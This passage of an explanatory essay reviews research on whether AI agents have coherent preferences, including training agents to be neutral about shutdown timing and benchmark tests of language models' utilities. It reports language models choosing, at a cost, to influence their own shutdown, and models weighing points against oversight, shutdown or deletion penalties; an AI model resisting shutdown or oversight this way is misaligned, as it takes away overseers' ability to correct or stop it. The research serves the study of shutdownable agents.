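A series of two runs with two possible lengths shows why the agent learns to randomise. Suppose it always collects the best coins, so that *c*/*m* adds up to 1 in each run. Its reward for the first run is 1. Its reward for the second is 0.9^0.5, or about 0.949, if it chooses the same length again, and 0.9^(−0.5), or about 1.054, if it chooses the other length. Always choosing the same length gives a total reward of about 1.949. Alternating would give about 2.054, but the agent can't alternate because the two runs look identical to it. If it chooses the long run with probability *p* each time, the lengths differ with probability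 2*p*(1 − *p*). This probability is highest at *p* = 1/2, where the average total reward is about 2.001.

Thornley and colleagues prove that for any series of more than one run, every policy that maximises this reward chooses between long and short runs with equal probability and collects as much as possible in each. The objective is an expected utility over the whole series, but it trains an agent that lacks a preference between long and short runs, in Thornley's sense that it chooses between them at random.

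In the main experiment, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. Neutrality measures how random the choice of length is, from 0 if the agent always chooses the same length to 1 if it is equally likely to choose either. Usefulness is the share of available coin value the agent collects, given the length it chose. The figures are averages over ten agents of each type after 131,072 runs.

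| Training reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Coins only | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Lower reward for repeated lengths | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The coins-only agents nearly always pressed the button, which gave them time to reach the most valuable coin. The others pressed it about half the time and lost little usefulness.

The reward formula divides by *m*, which developers may not know outside a toy world. When Thornley and colleagues left out this division, neutrality stayed above 0.5 as one coin's value ranged from a tenth of the other's to ten times the other's. But a neutrality of 0.5 means choosing one length about 89% of the time. This counts as a lack of preference under a definition that requires only that the choice be random, but an observer could reasonably call it a strong tendency.

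In a follow-up, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids for 100 million steps, using two common algorithms, PPO and A2C. On 200 new grids, the PPO and A2C networks scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, and 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness. Their usefulness was 11% and 18% higher than that of networks trained on coins alone, perhaps because random choices reduce overfitting. The scores for both algorithms were still well below the maximum, so the claim that a trained policy is nearly optimal can be false even on a five-by-five grid.

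Cullen and colleagues also converted the grids into multiple-choice questions for language models. In their first results, a model trained with the new reward scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality. In the updated work, they used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The updated work includes a harder test, in which a model can, at a cost, influence when it shuts down. Thornley's theory predicts that an agent with the right preferential gaps will never do this. According to Cullen and colleagues, Qwen's average probability of influencing its shutdown fell from 0.62 before training to 0.30 after it, while Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, influencing shutdown was each model's most likely choice on more than half of the prompts, compared with at most 1% afterwards. The training clearly carried over to a new kind of choice, but these models still influence their shutdown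 far more often than the theory predicts.

### How strong is the pressure towards coherence?

Katja Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments identify a real pressure even though they rule out no behaviour. She accepts Rohin Shah's point that, whatever a system does, some utility function fits it. She replies that coherence also depends on the beliefs and preferences that produce the behaviour, and that an incentive can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible.

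In her example, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week and upgrades to one with morning classes for $7. It then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings, so it now pays $6 for less access than it had at $5. These choices could still maximise a utility function that values this exact sequence. But if the program's internal workings favour gym access and saving money, and weigh them inconsistently from one comparison to the next, it has a reason, by its own standards, to change.

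Grace describes three ways this pressure could act: an agent may reform itself, its makers may change it, or coherent agents may outcompete it. She expects a reformed agent to resemble the original with less internal conflict. For example, an agent that is indifferent among exchange rates of 10 to 15 blue balls per red ball is more likely to settle on 12 than to start valuing some elaborate sequence of trades. It would then waste less and so pursue its goals more effectively.

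She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and notes that people still have Allais preferences after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts lists conditions under which an agent would reform itself. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, face a realistic chance of a large enough loss, treat that loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to alter its own preferences.

Grace's case is strongest for agents that actually waste things. A resolute agent that violates independence, or an agent that has preferential gaps and follows Petersen's rule, may have no such waste to fix. Pressure from the makers also depends on what they want, so it could push an agent towards randomising between lengths as easily as towards a utility function.

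Bales questions whether developers or competitors would remove every way of exploiting a system. He also finds no argument that violating the continuity axiom leads to a sure loss. An agent that violates it may pay a penny to avoid even the smallest risk of some terrible outcome. This may be unwise, but the agent gets rid of the risk in return. Avoiding sure losses therefore doesn't require acting as an expected-utility maximiser.

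Bales weighs the advantages of satisfying the other axioms against the disadvantages. A weakness matters only if someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the means, such as access to the goods involved. That person might also be able to cheat the system in a simpler way, for instance by giving it false information. Removing the weakness takes effort that could instead improve the system's knowledge of finance, and choosing by exact expected utility takes too much computation when the description of the world is detailed.

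He also gives a reason why self-improvement might not produce the coherence Omohundro expected. Suppose an AI system with cyclic preferences, A over B, B over C and C over A, designs a successor without the cycle. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A. By the original system's preferences, the successor is paying to get something worse.

Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete protection probably outweigh the benefits. He doesn't measure either, so this is a judgement, and the balance could change as systems become easier to improve. But he allows that AI systems may come close to maximising expected utility in situations they often meet or where exploitation is a serious risk. The policy-gradient formula supports this weaker prediction for ordinary training, because the pressure against a mistake that lowers reward depends on how often the mistake occurs.

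### Do markets remove incoherent agents?

Firms face strong competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can give a board cyclic preferences even when each director has a consistent ranking. In an example from Bales, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Boards that vote this way survive, which suggests that their cycles rarely do much harm or that voting has other advantages.

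Competition can even protect an inconsistent agent. If a trader charges the agent from the earlier example a cent to swap coffee for tea on Monday and another cent to swap back on Tuesday, a rival could win the agent's business by charging half a cent. Further competition would push the fee down to the cost of making the swap. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) shows that in a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that only shrinks what they own, even if their preferences are inconsistent over time. A monopolist could still exploit them. An agent's survival in a competitive market is therefore weak evidence that its preferences are consistent.

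Markets may select for accurate beliefs instead. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and two investors repeatedly divide their wealth between bets on heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they assign. One investor believes the true probability, and the other believes the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the ratio has grown by a factor of about 7.5.

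Lawrence Blume and David Easley study this kind of selection in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) and find that when investors can trade on every possible event, long-run survival depends on their beliefs and patience, but not on their attitudes to risk. If the accurate investor in the coin example spends 4% of their wealth each round and the less accurate one spends 1%, the less accurate investor eventually owns nearly everything. Selection for accuracy can also fail when investors cannot trade on some events. All the investors in the model maximise expected utility, so it shows which coherent investors survive, but not whether they would displace incoherent ones.

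## What do tests of present AI systems show?

Neither training nor competition guarantees coherence, so we have to measure how coherent present systems are. Most measurements are of large language models, which researchers can question thousands of times at little cost.

Andrews describes an early test in which Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods. The tasks involved risk, time, food and the model's attitudes to other people. The model's average score on Afriat's efficiency index was above 0.997, higher than people score in comparable experiments. The fruit buyer in the earlier example scored 0.8. However, a model has few opportunities to contradict itself with only two goods and a small number of budgets.

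### Testing the four axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, wrote a separate test for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

| Axiom | Task for the model | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Choose between the same two options twice, in both orders | Refusing to compare them, or changing the choice with the order |
| Transitivity | Compare three options in pairs | A cycle |
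| Continuity | Choose between $20 and a lottery over $30 and $10, as the chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100% | Switching between them more than once |
| Independence | Compare two lotteries, then mix both with a third and compare them again | Reversing the preference |

Andrews reports that violations of the axioms were widespread among models from several families, but substantially rarer when the models reasoned in writing before they answered.

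The results for continuity and independence are weak evidence of what the models prefer, because the prompts instructed them to maximise their monetary gain. One independence question offers a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise either way. The first option is at least as good whatever happens, so even a person with Allais preferences would choose it. A harder test would use options like those in the Allais paradox and give the model no goal.

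In other experiments, Tak and colleagues did leave out the goal. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose between a certain sum and a gamble. With reasoning turned on, it switched from one to the other almost exactly where their expected values were equal. This fits a utility function proportional to money, but it would also fit a model that treats every such question as a textbook exercise in expected value. The model also strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning to one with unknown odds.

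### Do larger models have utility functions?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each question in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), picked to fit the formula

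P(model chooses *x* over *y*) = Φ([μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)]),

where Φ turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the first outcome about 79% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen trios of outcomes formed a cycle. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, though the fit was still approximate. These prompts did not tell the model to maximise anything, so they test expected utility more directly than Tak and colleagues' prompts.

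Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how confidently a model chose. Confidence is a rough substitute for completeness, because the axiom allows indifference. A model that always picks whichever option comes first will choose each outcome half the time, so it will appear indifferent. Tak and colleagues would count the same behaviour as a violation. To distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, we would have to improve one option slightly, as Savage suggested.

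### Small improvements

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used improved and worsened options for a different purpose. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. People and a second model checked the resulting sets of seven, and 100 sets remained. Each model tested then chose between every version and each of 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair.

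A model that prefers saving 100 turtles to building a library should not prefer the library to saving 200 turtles. Ajayi and colleagues therefore gave models choices between a fixed alternative, such as the library, and a series of improving outcomes, such as saving more and more turtles. They measured how often a model's chance of choosing the improving outcome never fell over the series. The table shows this share for the models they tested both with reasoning off and with it on.

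| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The average over all 16 configurations was 59.5%. Yet when the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. This ability did not always carry over to comparisons with something else.

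Reasoning helped every size of GPT-5.4 but made GLM-4.5 worse. Size had no clear effect, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full model both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues point out that developers often train small models to imitate large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. With reasoning on, the average was 89% for outcomes about life and species but only 39% for those about personal freedom.

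The test is strict because a single small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If dips occurred independently at each of the six steps, a chance of about 8% per step would produce the average of 59.5%. A version's position on its ladder also predicted choices that Ajayi and colleagues had not used to fit their formula, so the models were far from choosing at random.

The test can also be too easy, because a model passes if it always or never chooses the ladder's outcome, however good or bad the version is. Claude Opus 4.6, which also wrote the ladders, had the highest score. But its choices changed little from one version to the next, so some of its passes may come from comparisons too one-sided to test it.

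Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overstated how coherent language models are, but the two sets of results are compatible. The studies used different models, and they also compared different kinds of options. Three outcomes picked at random from a list of 500 will often differ greatly in value, so a model can rank them correctly even if its preferences are only rough. Neighbouring versions on a ladder are much closer in value. A utility function may therefore predict most of a model's choices but fail when the options are nearly equal, where mistakes usually matter least.

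### Could someone profit from the inconsistencies?

Andrews, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed that incoherence in language models is directly exploitable by constructing Dutch books from the models' inconsistent probabilities and money pumps from their cyclic preferences. This supports the premise that incoherent agents are liable to choose dominated strategies, at least when their incoherence takes one of these two forms. They also reduced the violations by post-processing the models' outputs, so developers can remove some weaknesses without retraining a model.

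Andrews also reports that Paleka and colleagues (2025) asked models for forecasts of logically related events, such as an event and its negation. They found substantial inconsistencies even in models that reasoned at length. They measured inconsistency by how much someone could be sure of improving the forecasts without knowing the outcomes.

Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. We can subtract 0.05 from each so that they add up to one.

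| Weather | Squared error of 0.6 and 0.5 | Squared error of 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |
| No rain | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

The correction reduces the error by 0.005 in either case, so it dominates the original forecast. Paleka and colleagues also found that more consistent models made more accurate forecasts. In later work that Andrews cites, Chandak and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on the outcomes of forecasts. The model became more consistent, although the training did not target consistency. The argument from competence predicts this kind of pressure, but the result concerns beliefs and does not show whether the model's preferences fit a utility function.

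People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Tak and colleagues found the reverse in Qwen3-4B, whose stated selling prices were lower on average than its buying prices. If it would sell a mug for $4 and buy the same mug for $6, a trader could buy the mug, sell it back for a $2 profit, and repeat. The usual human pattern prevents some worthwhile trades but doesn't let a trader profit this way. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may make them favour prices that seem fair to the other side. The findings cover only stated prices, however, and the model might detect the loss if it had to make the trades one after another.

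### Different meanings of coherence

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested whether models trade one thing they might value against another. A model picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In five of the six versions, picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as human oversight, less computing power, shutdown or deletion, with a severity from 0 to 10. In the other version, picking 2 brought free time. Eight models played each version 50 times at every level.

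Mikaelson and colleagues classified only five of the 48 combinations of model and version as showing meaningful coherence. In these five, the model's choices changed substantially as the level rose, either smoothly or at one threshold. Another 17 showed weak trade-offs, and 26 showed none.

A model that shows no trade-off can still be coherent as defined here. The prompt told the models that their goal was to maximise points, and a model that always picks 3 maximises a utility function that counts only points. Claude Opus 4.1 always picked 3 in several versions of the test. When the penalty was deletion, it picked 3 only at severity 0. This fits either a utility function that makes deletion very bad or an agent that violates continuity by refusing any risk of deletion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept picking 3 up to severity 4, which suggests that it gave deletion less weight.

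Choices that moved back and forth as the level rose would be better evidence of incoherence. Mikaelson and colleagues classified 22 of the 48 combinations as unstable, a category that includes such patterns. But some reversals may be due to chance. If a model's true probability of picking 3 fell from 60% at one level to 58% at the next, the observed rate in 50 trials at each level would still rise nearly 40% of the time.

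These studies therefore test different properties, and an agent could fail each test while following a policy that wastes nothing.

| Study | To pass, a model must | An efficient agent that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tak and colleagues, on completeness | Choose the same way when the options change places | One that chooses at random when it has a preferential gap |
| Mazeika and colleagues, on lotteries | Value a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes | The resolute mean-minus-variance agent |
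| Ajayi and colleagues | Never choose an outcome less often after it improves | One that chooses at random between the ladder's outcomes and the alternatives because of a gap |
| Mikaelson and colleagues | Change its choice substantially as the level rises | One that cares only about points |

### One model, many roles

All these tests assume that the answers come from a single agent with one set of preferences, but a language model can answer very differently when a prompt gives it a role. Andrews reports that in a study by Wen (2025), models violated the revealed-preference axiom considerably more often after prompts assigned them specialist roles, such as economist or biotechnology expert.

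Tak and colleagues changed the role by asking Qwen3-4B to imagine that it was afraid. It then almost never gambled, even when the gamble had the higher expected value. When asked to imagine that it was angry, it gambled more often, even when the certain sum was worth more. Each pattern might fit some utility function, but no single function of money fits both. We can treat the prompt as changing the model's preferences. In that case the model may be coherent within each role, but anyone who can write its prompt can change what it pursues.

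The order of the options causes a similar problem. If a purchasing system prefers whichever supplier comes first in a list, a supplier can win the contract by getting to the top. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which gives a better estimate of any stable preference but hides this weakness. The unaveraged answers are more useful for predicting what a deployed system will do with a particular list.

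Stated preferences may also differ from what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. The utilities therefore have some connection to freer choices, but the model still only had to name a painting. Andrews describes work by Yamin and colleagues (2026), who found that models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their decisions in the same tasks.

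In one example, Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to choose between receiving $20 (option A) and $30 (option B). With no prompt about emotions, the model concluded in its written reasoning that it should answer "Indifferent" because it could not actually choose, but its final answer was B. When they told it to act angry, both its reasoning and its final answer were "Indifferent". Written reasoning is therefore not always a reliable guide to the answer that follows, though we can't tell from one mismatch how often the two differ.

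The age of the models limits all these findings. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, and Mazeika and colleagues published their results in February 2025. Ajayi and colleagues used much newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but developers have since released stronger ones. Reasoning improved coherence in most comparisons, so results for models without it may be a poor guide to current agents, which usually reason before they act.

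### From single choices to policies

Some experiments come closer to testing how choices fit together over time. Mazeika and colleagues described 20 small processes, each with two starting states that could lead to a good or a bad end state. If the good end has a utility of 10 and the bad one 0, a start with a 70% chance of the good end should have a utility of 7, and one with a 20% chance should have a utility of 2. The utilities fitted to larger models came closer to satisfying this rule, which is a version of the Bellman equation with chance included. The fit was poor when they substituted unrealistic probabilities, which suggests that the models' preferences reflected where each state would normally lead. However, the models only stated which states they preferred and did not have to act in the processes.

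The same study offered models $1,000 immediately or another sum after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a delayed sum is

amount / (1 + *k* × months),

for some number *k*. Larger models generally fitted this formula better than smaller ones. Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent abandon its plans. With *k* = 0.1, for example, an agent that must choose between $1,000 in 12 months and $1,500 in 18 months will value them as follows.

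| When the agent chooses | Value of the $1,000 | Value of the $1,500 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $455 | $536 | Wait for the $1,500 |
| In 12 months | $1,000 | $938 | Take the $1,000 |

Under exponential discounting, each month of delay reduces a sum's value by the same percentage, so the passage of time never reverses the preference. But GPT-4o chose only between money now and money later. It would show the reversal in the table only if, when the date arrived, it applied the same formula again, counting delays from that date. The experiment therefore suggests a possible failure of dynamic consistency but does not demonstrate one.

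Smaller models may not discount future rewards in a stable way. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B required a smaller premium for waiting when the delay was longer, while the larger Qwen3-8B required a larger premium, as expected.

Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether models avoided penalties in order to earn points in later rounds. They told the models that the current round was the last, which should make shutdown and deletion harmless to an agent that cares only about points. The models' choices changed in ways that did not fit a purely strategic explanation. But the models made each choice in a new conversation, so none had to follow a plan from one round to the next.

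Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested whether a model's predictions move in a foreseeable direction. They had a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. At each step they read off the probabilities it gave to its next answer. These predictions should satisfy

average prediction *k* steps later, given the answers so far = prediction now.

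A forecaster's probability for an event should equal the average probability they expect to give it later. This is called the martingale property. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.4 today but expects to give it 0.6 on average tomorrow might sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens, taking 40p for it today and buying it back tomorrow for an average of 60p.

Llama-3.1-8B's average prediction drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model a few answers it had given separately beforehand reduced the drift. Kim and colleagues also trained this model and OLMo-3-7B to make their early predictions match their later ones. This reduced the drift further on questions from three benchmarks but did not consistently make the probabilities more accurate. They note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it.

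Here "coherence" describes how a model's predictions of its own answers change within one conversation. The model receives no new information about the world and makes no bets, so these changes do not show that it would abandon a plan. Training can still reduce an inconsistency that appears only over a series of steps, which is relevant to whether developers could train agents to be dynamically consistent.

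A test that asks each question separately cannot show how an agent would behave in a series of connected choices. For example, an agent that follows Thornley's rule avoids options worse than those it has already turned down. In a new conversation, it has turned nothing down, so it may choose either of two options with a preferential gap between them. Its answers may look inconsistent even though it would lose nothing in a series of trades. Conversely, a model may answer each question sensibly but lose track of its plan during a long task.

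A test based on Yudkowsky's switch could separate these possibilities. Before the coin toss, the tester asks the model which policy it prefers and lets it pay a cent to move the switch to the gamble. After tails, the tester offers to move the switch back for another cent, and also asks a fresh copy of the model to choose between the same options. If the model accepts the second offer, it has paid two cents for nothing. If it refuses but the fresh copy chooses the certain million, the model is keeping to its policy, as a resolute agent would. If both choose the gamble, their choices fit a single utility function, and the test gives no sign that the model needs a plan to avoid the loss.
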